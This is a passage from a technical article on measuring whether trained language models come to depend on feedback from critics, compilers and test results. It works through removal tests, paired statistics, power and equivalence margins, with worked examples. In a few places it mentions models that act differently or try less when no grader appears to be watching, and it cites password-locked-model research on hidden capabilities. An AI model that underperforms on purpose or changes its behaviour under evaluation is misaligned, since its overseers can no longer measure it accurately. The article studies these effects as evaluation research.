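After all three stages, a perfect verifier choosing among nine answers would score 67.9%, 26.3 points more than a single answer. Voting among the nine answers, which needs no verifier, gains 12.4 of those points. Voting is the right condition for testing without the verifier if the product can generate nine answers per question. Otherwise, the right condition is a single answer, since that is what users would get.

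A perfect selector added 35.1 points after imitation and 26.3 after the later stages, so dependence on selection fell by 8.8 points. Training on verified answers had made correct answers more frequent, which left less room for a selector to improve the results.

A replacement critic also has to outperform voting, as in Mirzaei's comparisons. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 response scored 76.7%. Three copies debating their answers scored 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a simple vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

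### Removing only the critique

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, removed a critic but apparently still let models see whether their submissions had failed. They first trained models not to recall a well-known algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, then set programming problems with time limits that called for it. The models could run code and submit solutions, and a critic explained what had gone wrong after each failed submission. Without the critic, models still seem to have had the pass or fail result, since they sometimes attributed failures to the testing environment.

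The experiment covered 20 algorithms, with 128 trials for each. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking without hints:

| Critic | Trials that succeeded, on average | Algorithms recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 50% |
| The model itself | 30.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model | 36.6% | 50% |

The equal coverage in the last column suggests that critiques made the model succeed more often on algorithms it could already find, but did not help it find new ones. In each condition, the model never recovered ten of the algorithms, which lowers its average success rate. On the ten it did recover, it succeeded in 41% of trials without a critic, 60% with its own critiques and 73% with the stronger critic.

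Two further results support this reading. When the model critiqued its own work, its first submissions, written before any critique, already included every algorithm it would recover. With step-by-step hints, however, it recovered all the algorithms. The model could therefore write a working program for each algorithm once it had the idea, which the critiques apparently didn't supply.

Coverage depends on the number of trials. An algorithm that the model recovers once in a thousand attempts has only about a 12% chance of appearing in 128 trials. A critic could make such rare successes somewhat more common without changing the coverage figure.

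The critic probably helped partly by keeping the models working. Without it, they wrote less after each failure and sometimes gave up, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". Qwen's own critiques brought in no knowledge from another model, but they kept it working for more rounds. A sham critique, such as a general request to reconsider the approach, would help show how much of the 9.6-point gain came from simply prompting the models to continue. These models hadn't trained with the critic, so none of the gain reflects dependence learned in training.

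### Compiler feedback for proofs

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write complete Lean proofs and correct them using the compiler's error messages. During reinforcement learning, the models wrote a complete proof for half of the inputs and a first correction for the other half. The table compares independent proofs with attempts that include up to two corrections. MiniF2F contains school competition problems, and PutnamBench contains problems from a university competition.

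| Model and benchmark | Attempts | Without error messages | With error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MiniF2F | 32 | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| 8B, MiniF2F | 1,024 | 87.9% | 89.3% |
| 32B, MiniF2F | 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 32B, MiniF2F | 1,024 | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| 32B, PutnamBench | 32 | 43 of 644 | 57 of 644 |

The MiniF2F scores in both columns are pass@k, so the compiler still picks out the successful proof even when the model doesn't see its error messages. The small gaps between the columns therefore don't show that the models do well without a compiler, since a user without one would get a single unchecked proof.

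Attempts with error messages and corrections could use up to 40,000 tokens, compared with 30,000 for a single proof, so some of the gap may come from longer outputs. An evaluator would have to run the original Qwen3 models in the same two ways to find out whether training increased dependence on error messages.

*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) deliberately breaks correct proofs, then trains models to repair them using the compiler's messages. The models practise correcting proofs but not writing them from scratch, so a developer should test both skills after training.

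### Replaying saved reasoning

A message from a verifier partway through a problem changes the model's later reasoning, so comparing complete runs can't isolate the effect of one message. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) isolate that effect in *interwhen* by replaying saved reasoning.

Their system checks a model's reasoning as the model produces it. In a maze problem, for example, a separate run of the model lists the moves made so far and a program checks them. If the program finds an error, the system inserts a message into the reasoning.

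For the replay, Bhat and colleagues took saved reasoning from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and cut it off just after one of these messages. They made a second copy, identical except for the missing message. They then added the opening of a final answer to both copies and recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct one of four options.

The message raised this probability by an average of 32.6 percentage points on Maze and 7.9 on SpatialMap, another spatial reasoning task. On Maze, most of the increase came from the first message in a problem, which raised the probability from 0.40 to 0.88. Later messages added less because the probability was usually higher by then.

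Replay takes little compute, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy would fall in complete runs. It forces the model to answer immediately, whereas a model working without a verifier might go on to notice the mistake itself. It also includes only cases in which the verifier found a fault. Bhat and colleagues compared complete runs in which verifiers sent messages during the reasoning with runs in which the same verifiers checked only the final answer, with up to four attempts in each. Accuracy was higher with the messages, at 97.9% against 88.8% on Maze and 85.3% against 74.8% on SpatialMap. The difference was slightly larger on SpatialMap, although replay had shown a much larger effect on Maze.

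An evaluator could replay the same reasoning through a starting model and a trained model. If removing the verifier messages had a larger effect on the trained model, that would suggest that training had increased their influence, though the saved text will be less natural for whichever model didn't write it. Reading the messages first also helps, because a message that names the correct move gives away part of the answer.

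### Verdicts that carry no information

To test how the chemistry model responds to verdicts unrelated to the truth, Aneesh and colleagues returned its first answers with a fixed message, whether or not they were right. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with a neutral request to review the answer.

| Message | After imitation | After training on verified answers | After preference optimisation |
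|---|---|---|---|
| There may be an issue | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| The answer is wrong | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | −3.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| The answer is correct | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Sensitivity to negative feedback grew with training, mostly in the last stage, even though the training never put a verdict in the model's input and used verification only to choose examples. Mentioning an evaluator didn't increase the loss, although some models behave differently when there are signs that their output will be graded.

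The model seems to have treated "wrong" as an instruction to change its answer. After the last stage, this message made it abandon 32.3% of its right answers, compared with 3.6% after a neutral request. It fixed only 6.4% of its wrong ones.

However, the share of right answers that the model abandoned fell from 31.0% after imitation to 21.5% after the second stage, then rose to 32.3% after preference optimisation, only slightly above its level after imitation. Much of the increase in the loss since imitation occurred because the model had more right answers to lose. If the model had changed its answers at the first stage's rates but had the last stage's accuracy, the loss would already have been about 7.6 points.

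A model like this can do well with an accurate verifier, because the verifier rejects only wrong answers, but badly with a user who merely expresses doubt. An evaluator should check that the condition without a verifier contains no wording that the model might read as criticism. The neutral request lowered accuracy by less than a point at every stage here. These results come from one small model on one task, so evaluators should test other models separately.

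### When a model doesn't use good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use near-ideal feedback. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, saw the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It explained each mistake without revealing the final answer, and the model could try again for up to ten rounds. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, even the best models stayed 15–25% below the score they could have reached by using all the good feedback.

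The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the problems it never solved. Depending on the benchmark and on whether Claude used extended thinking, o4-mini attributed 63–100% of these failures to Claude not acting on clear and accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with 96% of a sample of o4-mini's classifications.

Detailed critiques were still much better than bare verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with full critiques, 26.7 points (eight of the 30 problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Models struggled partly because they repeated answers that had already failed. Scores improved when the researchers made the output more random and discarded repeated answers, but remained below the target.

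A model that uses feedback poorly has a small removal gap, as Qwen3 1.7B did on the exact-length writing tasks. For example, a model that scores 50% alone and 53% with a critic whose comments are always accurate has repaired only 6% of its errors. A later version that uses critiques better could have a much larger gap.

To check for this, an evaluator can read a sample of the failures that remain with the critic present and count how many came after a clear and correct critique. The evaluator needs to repeat this for each new model. The models in *Feedback Friction* date from early 2025, and newer ones can respond very well to precise feedback, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when a program told it how many words to add or cut.

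## Deciding whether a drop is real

A coding agent built on the model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 317 of 500 programming tasks with its usual instructions and 304 when told not to write test files. The drop of 13 tasks, or 2.6 percentage points, could mean the agent works less well without its own tests. It could also be chance, because a language model's output is partly random and the same agent solves a slightly different set of tasks on each run.

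These results come from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. The study used a prompt to change one of the behaviors of finished models. It had no starting model or matched control, and it did not test dependence created by training. It is still a good worked example because it gives the counts an evaluator needs to judge a drop in any removal test.

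The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. A task counted as solved if the agent's solution passed hidden tests written by humans. Chen and colleagues asked two models to write at least one new test file per task, and told two others to write none. In the table, "gained" tasks are those the agent solved only with the new prompt, and "lost" tasks are those it solved only with the original one.

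| Model | New prompt | Solved before / after | Gained | Lost | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 / 359 | 27 | 27 | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 / 366 | 17 | 22 | −1.0 (−3.4 to 1.4) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 317 / 304 | 43 | 56 | −2.6 (−6.4 to 1.2) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 300 / 291 | 48 | 57 | −1.8 (−5.8 to 2.2) |

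### Counting gains and losses

Both arms of a removal test should use the same tasks. Otherwise, the arm without feedback might do worse only because its tasks were harder. Using the same tasks also lets the evaluator compare the results task by task, which is called a paired analysis.

Kimi solved 261 tasks under both prompts and failed 140 under both, so those 401 tasks don't favour either prompt. Of the other 99, it gained 43 and lost 56. If the prompt made no difference to its overall success rate, each of those 99 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss.

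McNemar's test gives the probability that 99 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 56 to 43. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.23. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. For the drop to be significant, Kimi would have had to lose at least 60 of the 99 changed tasks.

An evaluator who cares only about drops can count just the splits with at least 56 losses, which halves the p-value to about 0.11. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this one-sided test for detecting damage to a model. The evaluator has to choose it before seeing the results, because choosing the direction afterwards doubles the intended rate of false alarms.

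Testing several models also produces more false alarms. With four independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Chen and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kimi's p-value was the smallest of the four, so it rose from 0.23 to 0.91. An evaluator who tests one model under several conditions, and would report a drop in any of them, needs the same correction. Naming one main comparison in advance removes most of the need for it.

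### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the drop might be, so the evaluator also needs an interval. Score each gained task as +1, each lost task as −1 and every other task as 0. The average of these scores is the difference between the arms:

$$d = \frac{43 - 56}{500} = -0.026$$

The average of the squared scores is the share of tasks that changed, 99/500 or 0.198. Subtracting $d^2$ gives the variance of the scores, and from that comes the standard error, which measures how much $d$ would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another:

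$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.198 - 0.026^2}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

The standard error is therefore about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of about −6.5 to +1.3. Chen and colleagues got −6.4 to +1.2 by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 500 tasks at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. The data are compatible with a serious loss, no loss, or a small improvement.

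If an evaluator had only the two totals and treated them as independent, the standard error would be about 3.1 points. Pairing the results by task reduces it to 2.0 without extra runs, provided the evaluator saves each task's result under the same label in both conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results but did not link them across conditions, so it had to compare three run averages per condition instead of 5,000 pairs.

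### How many tasks are enough

Power is the chance that a test detects a real drop of a given size. For 80% power, the true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors. A measured drop is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, and the true drop has to be another 0.84 larger for four in five measured drops to reach that threshold. With 500 tasks and Kimi's rate of change, the smallest drop the study could detect with 80% power is about 5.6 points. If Kimi's true drop was 2.6 points, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

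The number of tasks needed to detect a drop of that size is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.198}{0.026^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

An evaluator planning a new test should replace 0.026 with the smallest drop that would matter to users, and estimate the share of changed tasks from a pilot. Halving that drop quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Finding 2,300 good tasks may be difficult. SWE-bench Verified has only 500, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the tasks in training. A model that has memorized a fix can produce it with or without tests, so contamination could hide a real drop. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. A task that no correct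 program can pass uses compute in both arms and makes any drop look smaller.

Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and it got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these almost halved the benchmark and kept most of the questions whose results changed when they compressed the model. This is riskier in a removal test. If a model always solves a task with test results and never solves it without them, the task would look stable in ten runs with test results and would be removed, even though it shows the effect the evaluator is trying to measure.

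### Repeated runs

GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt, but the result changed on 54 tasks, with 27 gained and 27 lost.

The prompt may not have caused those changes, however, because an agent's results also vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent setups ten times each on these same 500 tasks. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, because tiny numerical differences changed a word early on and the agent then took a different path.

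The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 1.5 points. Two runs of an agent that varied that much would give different results on about 110 of the 500 tasks, even with the same prompt. For the least variable setup, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the results would differ on about 25. Kimi's 99 changes and GPT-5.2's 54 are both within that range, so the prompts may have caused few of them.

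To check whether a drop is real, an evaluator can run the original condition twice and count the tasks whose results change between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero. If results differ on 50 tasks between two runs of the original prompt, and on 54 between the original and new prompts, the new prompt has probably changed little.

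Running each arm several times also makes the estimate more precise. The evaluator averages the runs for each task, subtracts one arm's average from the other's, and calculates the standard error from those 500 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies directly, because a task's score can now be a fraction. Ten runs of 500 tasks don't count as 5,000 independent tasks, as Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

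Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates randomness in a model's answers from randomness in which questions are in the benchmark. Repeating the evaluation and averaging the results reduces only the first, which is usually the larger of the two when the models being compared are similar. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints increased a difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

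Suppose randomness in Kimi's answers accounts for three quarters of the variance in its comparison. Five runs per arm would then lower the smallest drop detectable with 80% power from 5.6 points to 3.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 2.8, so detecting a 2.6-point drop would still require more tasks.

An evaluator who cares only about these 500 tasks can ignore the second source of uncertainty. If Kimi varies as much as Bjarnason and colleagues' typical agent, their formula then gives about six runs of the full task set per arm to detect a 2.6-point drop, or 6,000 task attempts in total. These would cost roughly $4,800, since Chen and colleagues paid about $1,600 for 2,000. Most developers also want to know about other tasks, however, because their users will bring different ones.

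### Tasks that come in clusters

The 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects. If the agent depends on its own tests mainly in projects that are awkward to run, losses will be concentrated in those projects, and 40 tasks from one of them will provide much less information than 40 from different projects. Difficulty that is the same in both arms doesn't cause this problem, because it cancels out in the paired differences.

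The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the differences within each project before measuring how much those sums vary. In Miller's examples of single-model scores, clustering increased the standard error by 10% on one reading benchmark and tripled it on another, where many questions share a passage.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. If the 12 projects were equal in size and the differences within each had a correlation of 0.02, Kimi's standard error would rise from 2.0 points to about 2.7, and the interval would run from about −7.8 to +2.6. With only 12 projects, the clustered standard error is imprecise, so the evaluator should also report the gains and losses for each project. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and clustered results and corrects for multiple comparisons.

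### Checking that the removal worked

Telling an agent not to write tests doesn't always stop it. The share of tasks on which agents started or stopped writing test files as asked ranged from 36.8% for Gemini to 93.2% for GPT-5.2. This share can be low even when an agent follows the instruction, because an agent that already writes tests can't start. Gemini wrote test files on 62% of tasks under the original prompt and on nearly 98% when asked to write them. It followed the instruction well, but its behavior under the two prompts was too similar to show much about the value of tests.

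For the two models told to stop, the removal was incomplete:

| Model | Tasks with new test files, original prompt | Tasks with new test files, "no new tests" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 488 | 151 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 442 | 73 |

Kimi still wrote test files on 30% of tasks. Agents could also run the projects' existing tests or check their code with short commands, neither of which counted as writing a test file. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an instruction, and probably understates the effect of leaving the agent no way to test its work.

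The evaluator should keep all 500 tasks in the main result and report how often Kimi kept writing tests. Kimi lost a net 11 on the 340 tasks where it stopped writing them, but its own behaviour determined which tasks those were, and it may have kept writing tests where it most needed them.

The prompt reduced Kimi's test-writing rate by 67 points. If it affected results only by stopping Kimi from writing test files, the effect on the tasks where it did so would be about −2.6/0.67, or −3.9 points, and the interval, scaled the same way, would be roughly −9.5 to +1.8. That assumption is doubtful because Kimi also made 35% fewer model calls and used 49% fewer input tokens, and the new prompt removed a general reminder to test edge cases. In a removal test of a trained model, it is much better to block the feedback in the software that runs the agent than to rely on a prompt.

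Other differences between the arms can affect the result. Chen and colleagues took the original runs from a public leaderboard and ran the new prompts themselves. The version of the agent software differed for three of the four models, and the route to the model may have differed for two. Pairing by task can't correct for these differences. An evaluator should run both arms in the same period with the same software, changing only the feedback.

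### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

None of the four differences was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that the comparisons for the two models told to stop writing tests "do not establish equivalent effectiveness", because the intervals still include drops that could matter. In a newer study, *ExecCritic* (2026), feedback from generated tests raised GPT-5.6's score on SWE-bench Verified by 4.2 points, from 81.5% to 85.7%, but the gain on SWE-bench Pro was only 0.7 points. Kimi's interval easily includes a 4.2-point drop.

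A small study will often find no significant drop simply because it is small. To show that any drop is acceptably small, the evaluator needs a margin, which is the largest drop that would not change the decision about the product. A developer might decide that losing three tasks in a hundred is tolerable for users without tests. With the usual 5% error rate, the data rule out a larger loss if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the change in score is above −3 percentage points.

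Kimi's 90% interval runs from about −5.9 to +0.7, so it would fail this check. GPT-5.2's interval, −2.4 to +2.4, would pass, although its prompt added tests instead of removing them. If improvements beyond the margin also matter, the whole 90% interval has to lie between −3 and +3. This is the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure.

The margin has to be set before the results are known. Otherwise a developer could look at Kimi's interval, choose a margin of 6 points and claim that the agent works equally well without tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data but calls them exclusion bounds, which show what effects the data rule out but do not establish equivalence. A developer could fairly report Kimi's results in the same way, as ruling out a drop of more than about 6 points. Margins set in advance seem to be rare. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed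 Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none came with a numerical margin set beforehand.

Demonstrating a small drop also takes many tasks. For a margin $m$ and a share of changed tasks $p_d$, the number needed for 80% power when there is truly no drop is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \, p_d}{m^2}.$$

At Kimi's rate of change, a 3-point margin needs about 1,360 tasks and a 2-point margin about 3,060. Singh uses the same formula for the two-sided procedure, but this gives only about 60% power because the result has to pass both tests. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula restores 80% power and raises the number of tasks needed for a 3-point margin to about 1,880.

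A drop can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with a margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant differences, but none larger than 4.8 points. Whether differences of that size count as equivalent depends on the margin, and 10 points would be very wide for a product whose users are about to lose their feedback.

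### The wider interval for added dependence

Added dependence, the trained model's removal gap minus the starting model's, is harder to measure than either gap because it combines the uncertainty of both. If the two gaps are independent, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{added}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{trained}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{start}}^2}.$$

If each gap has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of 2.8 points, and its 95% interval extends 5.5 points either way, compared with 3.9 for a single gap. Detecting 2.6 points of added dependence would take about 4,600 tasks, twice as many as detecting a single gap of that size, and each task would need four runs instead of two.

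If all four conditions use the same tasks, the evaluator can calculate added dependence for each task and compute the standard error from those values. This gives a somewhat narrower interval if feedback tends to help both models on the same tasks, though it is usually still wider than the interval for either gap.

Testing the trained and starting models' gaps separately doesn't show whether the gaps differ from each other. Suppose the trained model's gap is 5 points and the starting model's is 2, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first gap is significant, which makes it look as though training created the dependence. But the difference between the gaps is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, and its 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +8.5, which includes zero.

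## Telling dependence from lost ability

In the invented example from earlier, the starting model solved 40% of problems without test results and the trained model solved only 32%. Suppose the evaluator has run enough tasks to be sure that the 8-point fall is real. It could still have several causes:

- The model has lost the skill.
- The model has the skill but uses it only when feedback appears in its input.
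- The model produces right answers but can't tell them from its wrong ones.
- The request without feedback looks unfamiliar, so the model misreads it or answers in a form the scorer can't read.
- The model tries less, or behaves differently in some other way, when it sees no sign of a grader.

A user gets the same 32% in every case, but the remedies differ. A developer may be able to fix an unfamiliar prompt by changing the product's instructions, but may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint to recover a lost skill.

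*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For a translation task, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

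A failure message that includes the expected output supplies part of the solution, so a good score with that feedback doesn't prove that the model has the skill without it. A bad score without feedback shows only that the model didn't show the skill in that test. Concluding that the model has lost the skill is a stronger claim, and always a somewhat provisional one, because a prompt that nobody tried might still elicit it.

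The evaluator can narrow down the causes with four checks, starting with the cheapest. The first compares the trained model with the starting model, both without feedback. If the trained model did worse, the other three checks should give roughly these results:

| Explanation | Reword the prompt or add examples | Draw many attempts | Train briefly without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is gone | Little change | The model never solves many problems that the starting model sometimes solved | Slow recovery |
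| Only feedback calls up the skill | Little change, though sham feedback may restore the score | Right answers still appear, but less often | Fast recovery |
| The model can't choose among its answers | Little change | Pass@k is high, but the model's own choice is little better than a random one | Depends on whether the training rewards choosing |
| The prompt is unfamiliar | Large improvement | Many answers are malformed or off-task | Fast recovery |
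| The model behaves differently without a grader | Improvement if the prompt mentions grading | Answers may be shorter or less carefully checked | Fast recovery, but perhaps only while the model expects grading |

Several causes can operate at once, so real results will often be less tidy.

### The starting model and the prompt

If the trained model scores at least as high without feedback as the starting model does, there is no overall loss to explain. This was the case for the models that Song and colleagues trained with critiques.

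A model can have the same average score after training but no longer solve some problems it used to solve. The evaluator should therefore compare the trained and starting models problem by problem, and give both enough tokens to finish their answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports that two small models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting model on programming problems when each answer could use 8,000 tokens. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did significantly worse than the starting model, whether they had one attempt or 64. The tighter limit cut off 61–82% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the starting model's. An evaluator who used only that limit might have concluded that the trained models had lost an ability.

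Unfinished answers can also exaggerate the gains from training. One starting model in the same study failed to finish 78% of its answers, which made the models trained from it look much better. Researchers should count unfinished and unreadable answers in every condition before proposing that a model has lost ability, since counting them takes little work.

The next step is to write several versions of the request without feedback. One might follow the training prompts' layout, another might be a plain request, and a third might specify the answer format. The evaluator can also add a few solved examples from outside the test set. If examples raise the starting model from 40% to 43% and the trained model from 32% to 42%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 1. That would suggest the trained model scored lower because the prompt was unfamiliar or because the skill needs a cue.

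Examples in a prompt can also teach. An example that shows how to lay out an answer is a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, but one that demonstrates the trick needed for the test problem is closer to the dictionary. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning without examples, so that examples wouldn't influence the reasoning. The starting models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but given enough attempts they also wrote well-formed, correct ones. Running the test with and without examples shows how much of a low score comes from format.

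If sham feedback brings the score back, the model had the skill and was waiting for a cue.

### Two models with the same score

If rewording doesn't help, the evaluator samples many attempts at each problem and calculates pass@1, pass@k and the self-selected best. This last score is the accuracy of the answer the model picks from its own attempts, by voting or by reading them, without a verifier.

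The last check is to train the model briefly on requests without feedback and see how quickly its score recovers. The starting model gets the same training as a comparison, because almost any model improves somewhat with practice.

Here are invented results, in percent, for two trained models that both score 32% without feedback:

| | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 40 | 32 | 32 |
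| Self-selected best of 16 | 56 | 47 | 39 |
| Pass@16 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Pass@1 after 25 training steps | 42 | 41 | 34 |
| Pass@1 after 200 training steps | 46 | 46 | 39 |

The starting model solves four fifths of the problems in 50% of attempts and never solves the rest. Model A still solves the same four fifths, but in only 40% of attempts. Model B solves two fifths of the problems in 80% of attempts and never solves the others. It has become more reliable on some problems but no longer solves many that the starting model could.

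The results of brief training support the same reading. Model A gains 9 points in 25 steps, while the starting model gains 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 1. Model B gains 2 points in those steps, the same as the starting model, and after 200 steps it is still 7 points behind. It has recovered almost none of what it lost relative to the starting model, which improved nearly as much with the same training. Model B's score would be misleading without this comparison, because it rises from 32% to 39%, almost back to its original 40%.

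Model A therefore probably depends on feedback, or on something else about the training prompt, while Model B has probably lost ability on many problems. The evaluator would need intervals for these differences and for the original drop.

The self-selected score shows whether a model can recognise its right answers. Model A's score rises from 32% to 47% when it chooses among its own attempts. If it had reached only 33% while pass@16 stayed at 80%, the model would be producing right answers but have almost no ability to pick them out. This weakness matters most in a product that generates several answers, but it can also affect a single attempt, because a reasoning model may try several approaches before committing to one.

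In the chemistry model of Aneesh and colleagues, training after the imitation stage hardly changed how well voting worked. After imitation alone, voting among nine answers captured about 50% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given, and after all three training stages it captured 47%.

Pass@k can also rule out a cause. At the tightest limit, Zhu and colleagues' ten-turn models fell below their starting pass@8 scores. Pass@8 requires only one success in eight conversations, so the fall can't have come from choosing the wrong conversation.

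### Narrower pass@k without any feedback channel

Reinforcement learning can lower pass@k even without a feedback channel, so a lower pass@k does not by itself show that the channel caused the drop. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

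Yue and colleagues conclude that training with a verifier makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but reduces the number of problems it can solve overall. The verifier scored these models' answers during training but added nothing to their input. If a model trained with test results shows the same narrowing, the test results may not be the cause. The evaluator should therefore give the matched control as many attempts as the trained model and compare their pass@k.

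The size of the effect is in dispute. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents every gain in pass@1 as a trade-off against pass@k, but notes earlier work in which longer training kept the trained model ahead. Yang tested whether the published reversals were statistically significant. This is difficult because pass@50 and pass@51 come from the same attempts and rise and fall together. Yang required the trained model to be significantly ahead at some smaller number of attempts and significantly behind at some larger one, with error bands that held for all numbers of attempts at once. Of nine public models tested at the usual token limits, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correction for multiple tests.

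Some reversals were real. Yang ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems absent from the training data, allowing about 32,000 tokens per answer. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points in pass@1 but lost about 2 points in pass@128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no loss that the data supported, and one of them stayed ahead throughout.

The small losses came from a few problems. For each of the two smaller models, the trained model failed every attempt at 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and it newly solved about a dozen. Training also had opposite effects on problems that were equally hard at the start. The starting model solved two competition problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, a model called ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

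Counting such problems is a good way to look for lost ability, but some will appear by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of failing every time in another 128. To estimate how many appear by chance, the evaluator can draw a second batch from the starting model and count the problems it solved in the first batch but not in the second. Chance doesn't explain everything in Yang's case. ProRL had failed to solve 22 such problems in an earlier evaluation, and it still hadn't solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each.

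ProRL and the other small model nearly always finished their answers on these problems, and typically more than half of the answers to each problem were the same wrong one. For nine of the problems ProRL could no longer solve, Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model. ProRL never succeeded when given 128 tokens or fewer. Given 4,096 tokens, nearly the whole solution, it succeeded 17.2% of the time but never solved five of the nine problems. In one case, it worked out the crucial step, then expressed doubt and went back to its usual wrong answer.

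An evaluator can use the same test on a model trained with feedback. Success would prove little, because the opening the model is given contains part of the solution. If the model fails even with a long, correct opening, that is much stronger evidence that the problem is something other than a missing cue.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that such losses will concentrate on problems the starting model rarely solves, because the model can settle on a wrong answer during training before it has sampled a right one. Evaluators should therefore group problems by how often the starting model solves them and compare the models within each group. They should use separate batches of attempts for the grouping and the comparison, because some problems look easy or hard partly by luck, and their solve rates will be closer to average in a new batch.

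Adding problems usually helps more than adding attempts per problem. In Yang's simulations of one comparison, about a million total attempts gave 88% statistical power when spread over 4,000 problems, but 49% when spread over 1,000. Each problem still needs enough attempts to support the claim being made. With 256 attempts, an evaluator can't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, but with 4,096 the two are much easier to distinguish.

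### When a high pass@k comes from guessing

Pass@k can make a model look as if it has kept a skill when it is only guessing. If a model picks at random from 30 possible answers, its pass@1 is about 3%, but its pass@16 is 42% and its pass@128 is 99%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a set of probability questions whose test answers took only 30 values. The untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts at each question.

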